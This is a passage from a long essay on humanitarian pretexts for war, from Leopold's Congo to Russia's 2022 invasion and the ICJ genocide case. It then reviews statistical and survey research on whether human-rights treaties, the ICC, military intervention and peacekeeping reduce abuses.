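Lawyers have argued about pretexts for four centuries. In 1625 the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius admitted that rulers used the rescue of other rulers' subjects as an excuse for conquest, but he held that a right does not disappear because evil men abuse it, just as the sea remains open to others though pirates sail it. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel objected in 1758 that this view gave the ambitious "numberless pretexts". Goodman (2006), in *Humanitarian Intervention and Pretexts for War*, quotes both men and takes a position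 closer to Grotius's.

### Civilising claims in the nineteenth century

By the end of the nineteenth century most international lawyers accepted a right of humanitarian intervention. Conquest was still largely lawful, so governments used humanitarian arguments mainly to win over rivals and their own public.

King Leopold II of Belgium told other governments that he would suppress the slave trade in the Congo basin and improve the lives of its people. The slave trade was real, and the United States and the main European powers recognised his claim to the territory in 1884 and 1885. His agents then forced villagers to collect rubber, taking hostages and killing people who resisted. Historians dispute the death toll, but many put it in the millions. The British consul Roger Casement documented the abuses in a 1904 report, and Belgium took the colony from Leopold in 1908.

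In 1898 US President William McKinley asked Congress to let him intervene in Cuba "in the cause of humanity". Spanish troops fighting Cuban rebels had forced villagers into fortified towns, where at least 100,000 died. Six European powers appealed for peace but did nothing more. Congress promised not to annex Cuba, but the promise did not cover Spain's other colonies, and the United States took Puerto Rico, Guam and the Philippines.

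### The Sudetenland, 1938

About three million German speakers lived in Czechoslovakia, most of them in the border areas known as the Sudetenland. In September 1938 Adolf Hitler accused the Czechoslovak government of persecuting them and told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that 300 of them were dead.

The Sudeten Germans had some real grievances, including high unemployment and a civil service that favoured Czechs. But in March Hitler had agreed with their leader, Konrad Henlein, that Henlein would make demands the Czechoslovak government could not accept, and in May he had signed a plan to destroy Czechoslovakia by force. Lord Runciman, whom Britain sent to mediate, reported that Czech rule was tactless and discriminatory but "certainly not 'terroristic'". He still recommended giving Germany the mainly German districts.

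Britain and France feared war, so at Munich they and Italy agreed to let Germany take the Sudetenland. Czechoslovakia had no seat at the talks. In March 1939 German troops occupied the rest of the Czech lands, where relatively few Germans lived. After that hardly anyone outside Germany believed Hitler only wanted to protect Germans, and within weeks Britain promised to defend Poland.

### Iraq, 2003

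The American and British governments based their case for invading Iraq mainly on its supposed chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and cited Saddam Hussein's cruelty as a further argument. The cruelty was well documented. In 1988 his forces had killed at least 50,000 Kurds, some of them with poison gas. But no massacre on that scale was under way in 2003. The lawyer Tom Farer, whom Goodman quotes, described the abuses as chronic and less severe than at various earlier times.

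Heller's *The Myth of Humanitarian Intervention* calls Iraq the most notorious case of a state using the protection of civilians as a pretext, because the US government promoted the war to the public as a mission of hope for Iraqis. This probably overstates how much the humanitarian argument mattered before the invasion. The few polls on the question found that only small minorities of Americans favoured invading to save the Iraqi people. Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, advised on 7 March 2003 that humanitarian intervention was not an appropriate legal basis for the war. Officials relied on the humanitarian argument much more heavily after searchers failed to find weapons of mass destruction.

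The United States and Britain abandoned their attempt to get a new Security Council resolution after France threatened a veto. UN inspectors were already in Iraq, and less than two weeks before the invasion their nuclear team reported finding no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme.

### Georgia, 2008

On the night of 7 August 2008, Georgian forces shelled Tskhinvali, the capital of the breakaway region of South Ossetia, where Russia had peacekeepers. Russia sent in its army and claimed self-defence. Its leaders also accused Georgia of genocide, and officials said about 2,000 people had died. The foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, invoked the responsibility to protect. Russian investigators later counted 162 dead civilians in South Ossetia.

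In 2009, an EU-commissioned inquiry led by the Swiss diplomat Heidi Tagliavini blamed Georgia for starting the war without legal justification, but found no support in law or fact for the charge of genocide. It also concluded that Russia's advance deep into Georgia went far beyond defending its peacekeepers, and that ethnic Georgians had suffered ethnic cleansing in South Ossetia.

France, which then held the EU presidency, negotiated a ceasefire within days. Russia then recognised the breakaway regions of South Ossetia and Abkhazia as independent states and kept troops in both. Only a handful of other governments recognised them. Nafziger (2014), in *Going to War*, cites the invasions of Georgia and Iraq as evidence that questionable pretexts are still a problem.

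### Ukraine, 2022

On 21 February 2022 Vladimir Putin said that almost four million people in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, faced "horror and genocide". Three days later he announced an invasion that he said was to protect them. Russian investigators had been opening genocide cases against Ukrainian officials since 2014. In a later indictment, Russian prosecutors allege that Ukrainian officials killed 5,000 civilians in Donetsk and Luhansk and that the area's ethnic Russian population had fallen by two million by 2022 (Israel National News, 2025).

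The UN human rights office had counted about 3,400 civilian deaths on both sides of the front from 2014 to 2021, including the 298 people aboard a Malaysian airliner. Only 25 of the deaths came in 2021. Even the Russian figure would not establish genocide without proof of intent to destroy a group, and populations also shrink when people flee a war.

Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution against the invasion. On 2 March the General Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw.

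### Ukraine v. Russia: the interim order

Ukraine sued Russia at the ICJ two days after the invasion began. Both countries accept the court's jurisdiction over disputes about the Genocide Convention, but Russia has not consented to let it judge the use of force in general. Ukraine therefore had to bring its case under the convention. Drummond points out in *Introductory Note to Allegations of Genocide under the Convention* that no earlier case under the convention was like this one, because Ukraine accused Russia of making up a claim of genocide rather than of committing genocide. Ukraine asked the judges to declare that it had committed no genocide and that Russia could not lawfully act on a false claim.

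Russia boycotted the hearing but argued in a letter that its legal basis for the invasion was self-defence, that the Genocide Convention does not regulate force between states, and that Putin had spoken of genocide without invoking the convention. Putin could thus use the accusation to justify the war in public without Russia relying on it in court.

In *Allegations of Genocide under the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment* (2022), the ICJ's judges only had to decide at that stage of the case whether the right Ukraine claimed was plausible. They noted that they had no evidence to support Russia's charge of genocide against Ukraine, and they thought it "doubtful" that the convention allows one state to use force in another to stop an alleged genocide. A government that believes genocide is taking place can call on the UN or sue, and Russia had done neither.

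On 16 March 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Russia to suspend its military operations, by thirteen votes to two, according to the Peace Palace Library's *Allegations of Genocide Case (Ukraine v. Russian Federation)*. Russia kept fighting despite the order. Judge Mohamed Bennouna voted for it because of the "tragic situation", but he objected, Völkerrechtsblog reports, that the majority had not based Ukraine's right on any provision of the Genocide Convention.

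### The 2024 ruling and the counter-claims

Bennouna's doubt proved well founded. The ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 2 February 2024* (2024) explains why the judges dismissed most of the case. They assumed for the sake of argument that Russia had made its accusation in bad faith. Even so, falsely accusing another state of genocide would not breach the convention's duty to prevent and punish genocide. Conduct in bad faith breaches a treaty only if it violates a duty the treaty contains. If the invasion was illegal, it broke the rules on the use of force, which the court had no jurisdiction to apply.

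The judges therefore voted twelve to four to drop Ukraine's claims about Russia's conduct, and thirteen to three to keep its request for a declaration that there is no "credible evidence" that Ukraine committed genocide in the Donbas. They held, as the court had in the Bosnian case, that a state must stay within international law when it tries to prevent genocide.

The court's president, Joan Donoghue, regretted that the case would now examine only the victim's conduct. She thought the judges could have decided whether Russia had interpreted and applied the Genocide Convention in good faith, since it lets them settle disputes about its interpretation. The court might then have ruled that Russia had misused the convention without ruling on the war as a whole. The majority's reading is more natural, but it means that a government can falsely allege genocide and invade on that basis without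 breaching the convention.

The case became harder for Ukraine in December 2025, when the judges voted eleven to four to admit eight Russian counter-claims (Ruseishvili and Solomakha, *ICJ's Recent Order in Ukraine v. Russia Genocide Case*, 2026). In them, Russia accuses Ukraine of violating the Genocide Convention and seeks reparations. The court gave Ukraine until 7 December 2026 to reply and Russia until 7 December 2027 to respond (ICJ, *The Court finds that the counter-claims submitted by the Russian Federation*, 2025), so a judgment is unlikely before 2028.

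The judges had only agreed to hear Moscow's arguments, but the Russian state news agency TASS reported that the court had in effect recognised "the validity of Moscow's arguments". The Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *Clinic and Partners Publish New Brief* warns that Russia can now use the proceedings to make a wide-ranging attack on the country it invaded.

Foysal (2026), in *The Ukrainian Genocide Allegations Case Revisited after the Russia’s Counter-claims Admissibility Order*, thinks the counter-claims may hurt Russia more than Ukraine. Ukraine had to prove a negative without knowing what evidence Russia relied on. Russia must now produce that evidence, which must be "fully conclusive". Foysal argues that if Russia fails, this would imply that the invasion was illegal on Russia's own terms. Russia could still answer that its legal case was always self-defence, though this would sound odd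 after years of trying to prove genocide. Foysal also notes that the judges could find that Ukraine did not commit genocide but that some credible evidence of it exists, in which case Ukraine would defeat the counter-claims but lose its one remaining claim.

So far the ICJ has been slow and has had no visible effect on the war. It may eventually find that Russia falsely accused Ukraine of genocide, which would help governments seeking reparations from Russia. To do more, the court would have needed a treaty that forbids false accusations of genocide, and Russia's advance consent to have judges examine its response to the supposed crime.

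### Venezuela and Iran, 2026

American officials mainly described the raid of 3 January 2026 that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, as law enforcement, since he faced drug charges in New York. Humanitarian language was more prominent over Iran. In January, Donald Trump threatened to come to the rescue of Iranian protesters if their government killed them, and Iranian forces killed thousands. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, Trump mainly cited threats to Americans, but he also told Iranians that the hour of their freedom was at hand. The case for war in Iraq had also rested mainly on security while promising liberation.

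### Would a legal exception make abuse more common?

The main reason lawyers give for opposing a right of humanitarian intervention is that states could use it as a pretext. The English lawyer Ian Brownlie called it "a general license to vigilantes and opportunists". Oscar Schachter, an American, preferred forgiving an occasional justified breach to recognizing such a right. In a paper from the 1980s, the British Foreign Office reported that the scope for abuse "argues strongly against" creating one. Britain relied on such a right in Syria about three decades later.

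Heller adds that the world would lose little by refusing. He reviews eleven interventions since 1991 and finds that only one, in northern Iraq that year, both lacked Security Council authorisation and may have been primarily humanitarian. He has doubts even about that one. But his test is strict. It excludes Kosovo because NATO had other motives, even though a government with other motives can still aim to stop the killing.

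Goodman, then at Harvard Law School, argues that legalising humanitarian intervention would probably discourage wars with ulterior motives. Governments that want a war already find a legal excuse, usually self-defence, so one more adds little. But the excuse they choose affects what happens next. Goodman cites data on disputes since 1816 in which one state threatened or used force against another. When a major power confronted a minor one, about 48 per cent of disputes over territory led to war, compared with 12 per cent of disputes over how the other state was governed. A leader who talks about rescuing people rather than taking land may therefore start a dispute that is less likely to lead to war. The leader's supporters may also come to believe the stated reason and expect the fighting to stop once the people are safe.

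Goodman calls these inferences speculative. The data had no separate category for humanitarian disputes. Territorial disputes may also be dangerous because governments care so much about land, in which case an aggressor who wants land will be just as dangerous when he gives genocide as his reason. A leader's rhetoric can also trap him into fighting on. The political scientist Jack Snyder, one of Goodman's sources, describes how the British prime minister Lord Palmerston felt bound by his own rhetoric and pressed his negotiators not to make concessions. People who believe that a neighbouring government is committing genocide are unlikely to want a quick compromise with it.

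The cases support Goodman's point that states already have plenty of excuses for war. The UN Charter contains no humanitarian exception, yet Russia accused Georgia of genocide in 2008 and Ukraine in 2022, and also claimed self-defence. The main false claim used to justify the invasion of Iraq was about weapons.

There is much less evidence that humanitarian language restrained anyone. Hitler promised to protect Germans but still occupied Prague. Putin said he was protecting the Donbas, but he sent troops towards Kyiv and in September 2022 claimed to annex four Ukrainian regions. Russia stopped short of the Georgian capital in 2008, though foreign pressure and limited aims could explain that equally well. Goodman recognised that dictatorships might behave differently, and neither Hitler nor Putin faced a free press asking whether anyone had been rescued. Iraq fits his theory better. So few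 Americans would have supported invading just to save Iraqis that a government with only that argument would have struggled to start the war.

In 2022, a humanitarian exception would also have let hesitant governments put off condemning Russia's invasion by saying they were waiting for the facts. Without one, the 141 governments that voted against Russia did not have to investigate the Donbas first, because even a real genocide there would not have entitled Russia to invade on its own authority. The essay *Humanitarian Intervention* proposes a narrower change, an affirmative defence that an intervener could plead after using force. The intervener would presumably have to prove its case, which would make false accusations riskier, but only if a court had jurisdiction to hear it.

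### Which safeguards would have caught which abuse

The 2001 commission on intervention required "right intention", which outsiders cannot observe. A ban on keeping territory, bases or resources after an intervention is easier to apply, because outsiders can see whether the intervener has kept them. The table compares this ban with collective authorisation and independent fact-finding.

| Case | Collective authorisation | Independent fact-finding | Ban on gain |
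|---|---|---|---|
| Congo, 1885 | No: the powers recognised Leopold's claim | Yes, but about twenty years late | Yes |
| Cuba, 1898 | Unclear: no international body could authorise force | No: the suffering was real | Partly: Congress's promise covered only Cuba |
| Sudetenland, 1938 | No: four powers approved the transfer | Yes, but Britain and France gave way anyway | Yes |
| Iraq, 2003 | Yes: the Council would not approve | Yes for nuclear weapons; past atrocities were real | Not clearly: no annexation |
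| Georgia, 2008 | Yes: Russia had no authorisation | Yes, a year after the war | Partly: Russia kept troops in two regions |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Yes: Russia had no authorisation | Yes: UN monitors already had figures | Yes |

Collective authorisation makes pretexts harder to use because a government has to show its evidence to others that do not share its interests. It failed in the Congo and at Munich because powerful states bargained over people who had no say. A group of owners deciding when to intervene could treat a weak member the same way, unless that member and others like it had votes. Authorisation can also block a genuine rescue, as the dispute over Kosovo showed.

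Fact-finding worked fastest where observers were already in place before the accusation. UN monitors had been counting deaths in the Donbas for years, so governments could judge Putin's claim of genocide immediately. Investigators who arrive after a war can correct the historical record, but too late to help governments decide whether to support the invasion.

A ban on gaining from an intervention would have applied to Leopold, Hitler and Putin, who all took the land whose people they claimed to protect. The ban requires no judgement about motives, but it applies only after an intervention, and someone must then make the intervener give the land back. It should also be narrow, because a rule against every benefit, such as the security India gained from Bangladesh's independence, would discourage the neighbours who are most likely to act.

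These safeguards can make it easier for others to recognise a false claim and refuse to help the state making it, but they could not have physically stopped Germany, the United States or Russia. They would do little to protect an owner who admitted no inspectors, because nobody could check a neighbour's accusation of atrocities. Accepting inspection in advance would therefore protect an innocent owner as well as the people living on its holdings.

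## Statistical studies and survey experiments on whether the norms change behaviour

Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without the UN Convention against Torture in the 1980s or the bombing of Libya in 2011. To estimate what the rules have achieved, they compare many countries or wars and try to adjust for the ways in which these already differed. Most of these studies are about treaties, the ICC or armed intervention, not peremptory norms as such. Survey experiments test the narrower question of whether people change their opinions when they learn what the law requires.

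### Why states that join treaties differ from those that do not

Suppose a treaty against torture has no effect. Ten democracies each torture 200 people a year, and ten dictatorships each torture 1,000. Eight of the democracies and two of the dictatorships join. Members then average 360 victims a year and non-members 840, so the treaty seems to prevent more than half of the torture.

The bias can also make a treaty look harmful. The political scientist James Vreeland argued in 2008 that dictatorships with several parties torture more people than those with none, because more of their citizens risk opposing the government. The parties also press the government to join the Convention against Torture. Such countries would both belong to the convention and torture many people even if joining had changed nothing.

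A government may also decide whether to join a treaty at the same time as it decides whether to comply, so Powell and Staton argue in *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* that researchers should analyse the two decisions together. A government that intends to keep torturing risks little by joining if its judges never rule against it, but much more if they are independent.

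Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as wealth, population and civil war. They can also match treaty members with similar non-members, or compare a country before and after it joined. But these methods cannot remove a difference that nobody recorded. If a new president wants to end torture, she may both sign the treaty and sack the torturers, and researchers will wrongly attribute the decline in torture to the treaty.

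### Treaties, constitutions and torture

Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) used data on 166 countries over nearly forty years to study whether countries treat people better after joining a human rights treaty. On a scale from 1 (little or no torture) to 5 (rampant torture), members of the Convention against Torture averaged 2.70 and non-members 2.76. Members of the Genocide Convention also scored only slightly better than non-members.

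She then adjusted for democracy, wealth, war, population and each country's score the year before. No treaty was reliably associated with better practices, and several were associated with worse ones, although she found some evidence of improvement in fully democratic countries. She argued that governments earn praise for joining while hardly anyone checks what they do next, so joining can relieve the pressure for real reform.

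Hathaway's results were too unstable to prove that treaties do harm, and she did not claim to have proved it. The Torture Convention was associated with significantly worse scores only when she left out a separate adjustment for each country, while the result for the Genocide Convention was significant only when she included it. She also acknowledged that worse governments might be more inclined to join, and that outsiders might simply learn more about abuses in member countries.

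Beth Simmons argued in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that treaties work by giving local people something to use in lawsuits, campaigns and parliamentary debates. Treaties should then have the largest effect in countries between stable democracy and stable dictatorship, because stable democracies have less to fix and nobody in a stable dictatorship can safely sue the government. She found that the Convention against Torture reduced torture mainly in countries with some recent experience of democracy.

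To deal with selection, Simmons looked for influences on joining the treaty that should not affect torture in any other way, such as a country's legal tradition and how many of its neighbours had joined. This is better than a simple comparison, but the neighbour measure can mislead, because when democracy spreads through a region, governments there may sign treaties and stop torturing people for the same reason. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2007), in *Justice Lost!*, were gloomier about similar evidence, warning that treaties may fail where governments abuse people most.

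All of this work depends on abuse scores, which researchers mostly derive from annual reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International. Suppose police tortured 1,000 people in 1980 and 600 in 2010, but monitors uncovered 200 of the earlier cases and 500 of the later ones. The country would seem to have become much worse, even though torture had fallen. In *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, Fariss (2014) argued that something like this had happened worldwide, because monitors now look harder and count more acts as abuse.

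He built a statistical model that combines several sources to estimate each country's underlying human rights record. The model allows the standard behind the annual reports to change over time. To keep the scale consistent, it uses records of mass killing, which researchers can revise as evidence emerges. Human rights had not improved in 35 years in the uncorrected scores, but they had in his estimates. The relationship between membership of the Convention against Torture and respect for human rights also changed from negative to positive.

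The correction matters a lot for interpreting Hathaway's results, because countries joined the Convention while monitoring was improving. But it assumes that the records of killing kept a more constant standard than the annual reports. If governments shifted from murdering opponents to torturing them, the model could show progress even as torture increased. In 2018 the political scientists David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov disputed both that the standard had changed and that human rights practices had improved. Even if Fariss is right, a positive correlation doesn't show that the treaty changed governments' behaviour.

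In *The Failure of Constitutional Torture Prohibitions* (2015), Chilton and Versteeg found that constitutional bans produced no statistically significant or practically meaningful reduction in torture. Such bans might be expected to work better than treaties, since local judges can apply them directly. The study used newer torture data that correct for earlier biases, and it used information about countries' constitutional commitments to reduce the selection problem. In a summary of the research, Chilton and Versteeg acknowledged that the data are flawed and that bans may need more time to work. According to a guest post by Chilton and Versteeg, about 84 per cent of countries now have such a ban, which leaves few countries without one for comparison. Those few may also ban torture in ordinary legislation.

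### Deterrence by the International Criminal Court

Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons, in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (2016), asked whether governments and rebels kill fewer civilians when they risk prosecution. Their data, from 1989 to 2011, cover 264 rebel groups and 101 states that had experienced civil war since 1945. They counted civilians killed deliberately, excluding people caught in crossfire.

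Jo and Simmons estimated that, after adjustment, a government that had joined the ICC killed about 53 civilians for every 100 killed by a similar non-member. Joining made no difference to killings by rebels, who do not sign treaties. But both governments and rebels killed fewer people when the prosecutor had recently been more active. One more investigation a year, sustained for three years, was associated with 43 per cent fewer killings by governments and 17 per cent fewer by rebels. Membership also seemed to reduce killings more in countries that depended on foreign aid or had a growing number of human rights groups. Jo and Simmons inferred that leaders fear losing support as well as going to prison.

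Jo and Simmons tried to rule out selection by matching members with similar non-members, and the result held. Their finding about the prosecutor's activity is weaker because they counted investigations and warrants worldwide. The measure was therefore the same for every country in a given year, and anything else that restrained armies in those years could have produced the same pattern. The estimates also depend heavily on a few episodes of killing, because governments deliberately killed civilians in only 27 per cent of the civil-war years in the data.

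Later studies mostly agree that the International Criminal Court reduces killing, but they disagree about which side it deters. Alyssa Prorok reviews them in Just Security's *International Criminal Court Intervention in Civil Wars*. McAllister found in 2023 that the court deters rebels better than governments. Broache and Kore, also in 2023, found that it reduces atrocities overall but apparently not sexual violence. Prorok's own study of civil wars in 48 countries found no sign that the court helps to end them. It also found that the court prolonged wars when leaders had little to fear from their enemies at home, since peace would then mainly expose them to arrest. A 2021 LSE article on Darfur warned that arrest warrants can lead to more violence against civilians.

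The newest work, Alleyne and Morales-Arilla's *Effective Threat, Ineffective Action* (2026), tries to identify when legal pressure helps. It examines 14,590 killings by Venezuelan security forces between 2016 and 2024. On 27 September 2018, six countries asked the ICC prosecutor to investigate Venezuela. The researchers fitted one trend to the weeks before that date and another to the weeks after, and measured the gap between them. Killings by forces under the president's command were about 11 a week, or 32 per cent, below the predicted 36. Killings by the same forces did not fall after the prosecutor concluded in December 2020 that crimes against humanity had probably taken place.

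They argue that a threat works while its target can still avoid the punishment. In 2018 the government might have hoped to prevent an investigation by killing fewer people. By 2020 it had survived a political crisis through repression, and staying in power had become its best protection from prosecution. Miller (2023), in *Without an army*, similarly uses assurance to explain how ICC indictments reduce atrocities, since people have little reason to stop killing if they expect the same punishment either way.

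However, the fall in 2018 may have had other causes. The United States sanctioned several of President Nicolás Maduro's closest associates two days before the referral, and the UN Human Rights Council adopted its first resolution on Venezuela on the day of the referral. Alleyne and Morales-Arilla use local police as a comparison because the ICC was less likely to pursue them, and killings by local police did not drop. But the predicted figure was under three killings a week, so a drop would have been hard to detect. The study offers a plausible explanation for a single case and does not establish a general law.

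In *The International Criminal Court and Organised Violence*, Cacciatori and Kivimäki (2025) examine all 15 of the court's operations. They find that deaths fell after the court became involved, but fell less where great powers had committed military resources. They conclude that the court does better through cooperation than through deterrence. The smaller fall could also be because great powers send forces to the most intractable wars. The court, like armed interveners, may also tend to get involved near the peak of the killing, when deaths might have fallen anyway.

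Warrants seem to work best alongside other pressures. *Justice v. The Terminator*, a draft paper by Jo, Simmons and Park, studied warrants from 1989 to 2019 and found modest reductions in killing by armed groups whose support was already weak. Its main example is M23, a Congolese rebel group led by Bosco Ntaganda. Killings fell around the time he surrendered, but M23 had also just lost Rwanda's backing, after the United States and the European Union cut aid to Rwanda. Foreign governments may have acted partly because of the warrant. If so, the court helped reduce the killings, but it could not have done so alone.

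Part of the effect may come from subordinates' fear of being prosecuted themselves. Alleyne and Morales-Arilla suggest that individual officers may have held back in 2018 for this reason. An owner who used AI systems to do the killing would not depend on officers who could be deterred in this way.

### Intervention and the killing of civilians

In a 2005 study, Matthew Krain tested whether outside force reduces the killing in ongoing genocides and politicides (mass killings of political opponents). He covered all cases from 1955 to 1997, ranked each year of killing by its death toll, and compared interventions by whom they helped or opposed. The killing was more likely to slow or stop when outsiders openly fought the perpetrators or helped their targets. Impartial missions made no clear difference. According to ScienceBlog's *Direct military interventions can slow or stop genocide*, even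 one country acting against the perpetrator had a measurable effect, and such interventions generally did not make matters worse for the victims.

In *Armed intervention and civilian victimization in intrastate conflicts* (2012), Reed Wood, Jacob Kathman and Stephen Gent studied civil wars from 1989 to 2005. They argued that an army that is losing ground turns on civilians because it needs their supplies and can no longer police them. They therefore expected outside help for one side to make the other more violent, and they found that intervention on the rebels' side raised government killings of civilians by about 40 per cent. The Monkey Cage's *Do Military Interventions Reduce Killings of Civilians in Civil Wars?* (2013) reported this finding when the United States was considering strikes on Syria.

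Worsening wars may attract foreign armies, as a reader of The Monkey Cage objected, so selection could account for some of the 40 per cent. Selection might equally have made the interventions Krain studied look more effective than they were.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different kinds of violence. Krain studied campaigns of extermination that were already under way, where perpetrators were showing little restraint. Most of the wars in the 2012 study were not genocides, and many interveners wanted their side to win regardless of the harm to civilians. The effect of intervention also changes over time. In *Managing Threat, Cost, and Incentive to Kill*, Kathman and Wood examined mass killings from 1955 to 2005 and found that intervention tends to increase the killing at first, because perpetrators hurry to finish before outsiders can stop them. In the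 longer run, impartial missions were the most effective, which does contradict Krain. The timing of the killing in Kosovo fits Kathman and Wood's findings, though NATO was hardly impartial there.

The most encouraging evidence comes from peacekeeping. Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon (2013) compared monthly killings of civilians in African civil wars from 1991 to 2008 with the number of UN personnel present. Their model predicts about 106 civilian deaths in a typical month with no UN troops and fewer than two when 8,000 are present. Deaths were also lower when more UN police were present, but unarmed observers did not help, presumably because they could report an attack but not stop it.

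Those figures probably overstate what another 8,000 soldiers would achieve. The UN often deploys large forces after a ceasefire, when killing is already falling, though it also tends to choose difficult wars, which would bias the result the other way. Peacekeepers also normally need the host government's consent. Hanne Fjelde, Lisa Hultman and Desirée Nilsson found in a 2019 study that peacekeepers protected people from rebels but had much more trouble restraining governments. The results therefore provide little evidence about forcing an unwilling ruler to stop.

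The perpetrator's military capacity may also matter. Chae (2025), in *Military capacity and state-perpetrated killings during internal conflicts*, argues that greater capacity has two opposing effects. It helps a government control soldiers who might otherwise loot and kill without orders, but it also lets leaders who want a massacre carry it out more efficiently. Chae argues that the second effect outweighs the first when the government faces little political penalty for killing civilians. Obedient AI forces would end unauthorised killing but not massacres that leaders ordered.

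### Does the hope of rescue encourage rebellion?

Moral hazard is a term from insurance. People who have insured their car against theft have less reason to lock it. Alan Kuperman, whose criticism of the Libyan intervention relied on its death toll, argues more generally that promising to rescue groups can encourage them to rebel. In *Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention*, he notes that most groups do not rebel, even when they suffer discrimination. A group that expects to lose on its own may still rebel if it thinks a massacre will bring foreign help. *Mitigating the Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* (2007) sets out the sequence: the group rebels, the state retaliates before help arrives, and an occasional success encourages other groups to try.

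Kuperman's main cases are Bosnia and Kosovo, where he interviewed leaders who had counted on Western support. He also cites broader evidence that rebellion is dangerous. The sociologist Helen Fein identified 19 genocides between 1945 and 1988, at least 11 of which were retaliation for a real or perceived challenge. Another study found that mass killing became about 18 times as likely when both the guerrilla threat and civilian support for the rebels rose from moderate to high. But nobody seriously expected humanitarian rescue during most of the period Fein covered, so groups evidently rebelled without expecting rescue, and governments still retaliated.

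Kydd and Straus (2013), in *The Road to Hell?*, built a formal model that includes both the risk that intervention encourages rebels and the hope that it deters governments. They concluded that intervention can have perverse effects, but that interveners can reduce them by staying fairly neutral and by imposing other penalties on leaders who commit atrocities.

A much simpler model with invented numbers shows why. A government and a minority divide something worth 100, of which the minority now gets 10. If the minority rebels, the winner takes everything. The minority loses 10 by fighting, and another 10 if the government commits atrocities. Its chance of winning is 50 per cent without atrocities, 20 per cent if there are atrocities and outsiders stay out, and 70 per cent if atrocities bring outsiders in on its side.

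| Chance that atrocities bring a rescue | Rebels' chance of winning if there are atrocities | Does the government gain from atrocities? | Value of rebelling (peace is worth 10) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | Yes | 20 − 20 = 0 | Peace on bad terms |
| 40% | 40% | Yes | 40 − 20 = 20 | War with atrocities |
| 80% | 60% | No | 50 − 10 = 40 | War without atrocities |

The worst outcome occurs when the chance of rescue is between 20 and 60 per cent. The rebels then think rebelling is worth the risk, but the government is not afraid enough to hold back. Interventions over the past few decades were selective and unreliable, so many groups that had any hope of rescue probably faced odds in that range.

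Neutrality helps because it makes rebellion less attractive. At a 30 per cent chance of rescue, rebelling is worth 15 if the outsiders fight for the rebels, but only 9 if they just protect civilians and restore the original even odds, so the minority stays at peace. A personal penalty for leaders, such as prosecution, can deter atrocities directly. In the 40 per cent case, atrocities raise the government's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent, so a penalty worth more than 10 to its leaders would deter them, although the rebels would still fight.

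Better terms would do more than either. If the government gave the minority 45, the minority would not gain by rebelling, however likely rescue was. Kuperman's proposals in *Mitigating the Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* include pressing states to address the grievances of non-violent groups, and refusing to help rebels unless the state's retaliation is grossly disproportionate. The first row of the table also shows an uncomfortable implication of the moral-hazard argument, which is that without any hope of rescue there is no war only because the minority is too afraid of a massacre to resist.

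Other models disagree about the best policy. Kydd (2022), in *Penalizing Atrocities*, finds that building up rebels to create a balance of power leads to more atrocities and a longer war, and contrasts this with penalizing the government for atrocities. Adam Meirowitz and colleagues, in *Third-Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization*, include the decision to arm and find that the most natural kinds of intervention under R2P are largely self-defeating. *Interventions and Conflict Incentives* (2009) warns that failing to intervene can also start wars by leaving aggressors undeterred. It even suggests that interveners might do best to act at random, since certainty encourages one side or the other to attack, though a government would find this policy hard to justify to the people it chose not to rescue.

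A model can show that moral hazard is possible, but not how often it happens. Alex Bellamy and Paul Williams replied to Kuperman in 2012 that rebellions and mass killings had not become more common as R2P developed. This counts against a large effect but doesn't rule out a small one, because other changes could have reduced rebellions at the same time. The insurance analogy is also imperfect, because outsiders can usually see who started a rebellion and refuse to reward it, while insurers often cannot see how careless a customer has been. On this evidence, moral hazard is a good reason to attach conditions to rescues, but a weak reason to rule them out.

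### Public opinion and the law on torture

Geoffrey Wallace's *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture* (2013), a randomised survey experiment, tested whether Americans support torture less when they learn of a legal commitment against it. They did, but the effect was modest and depended on how the experiment described the commitment.

In a later, less encouraging test, *International law, constitutional law, and public support for torture*, Chilton and Versteeg (2016) told some respondents that torture violates international law and others that it violates the constitution. Among respondents who saw neither argument, a bare majority supported torture. Both arguments reduced support slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Americans had been arguing about torture for more than a decade by then, and most had probably made up their minds.

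Legal arguments seem to work better on less familiar subjects. Sarah Kreps and Geoffrey Wallace found in 2016 that Americans supported drone strikes less after reading criticism that the strikes broke international law. But the law can also provoke resentment. In a 2020 experiment in Turkey, Kevin Cope and Charles Crabtree found that reminding people of their country's legal duties to refugees made them less willing to accept refugees.

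These experiments measure what people say in a survey minutes after reading a short text. A government might ignore a small change in opinion, and its opponents would normally argue the other side. Public opinion also restrains only rulers who need public support, so an owner who depended on neither voters nor customers could ignore it completely.

### The missing comparison

The best-supported finding in this research is that legal rules work through people who can hold leaders accountable for breaking them, such as judges, voters, campaigners and aid donors. Simmons found this for treaties, and Jo and Simmons found it for the ICC. *Searching for Deterrence at the International Criminal Court* likewise concludes that the court can help prevent violence, though not because of its power to punish. The studies of force disagree much more, particularly about whether outsiders should take sides.

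None of these studies measures what peremptory status adds. The ban on torture binds both members and non-members of the Convention, so comparing them can only show what the treaty adds to that ban. If the peremptory norm had halved torture in every country, the gap between the two groups could still be as small as the one Hathaway found. She similarly noted that treaties might improve conduct as much among non-members as among members.

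Comparing periods doesn't isolate the effect of peremptory status, because peremptory norms have no clear starting date and gained acceptance over the same decades in which democracy spread, the Cold War ended and monitoring improved. Researchers could compare torture with a similar abuse that is illegal but not banned by a peremptory norm. However, states gave the strongest status to the bans on acts they already condemned most, so any difference in behaviour could reflect that condemnation instead.

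An experiment could at least test whether presenting a ban as having no exceptions has an added effect on opinion. One group would read that a treaty forbids torture, and another would read the same text with a sentence added saying that no government or agreement can ever permit it. Researchers would then compare the two groups' answers. The experiments on torture described here did not test this, because they compared a legal ban with no mention of the law.

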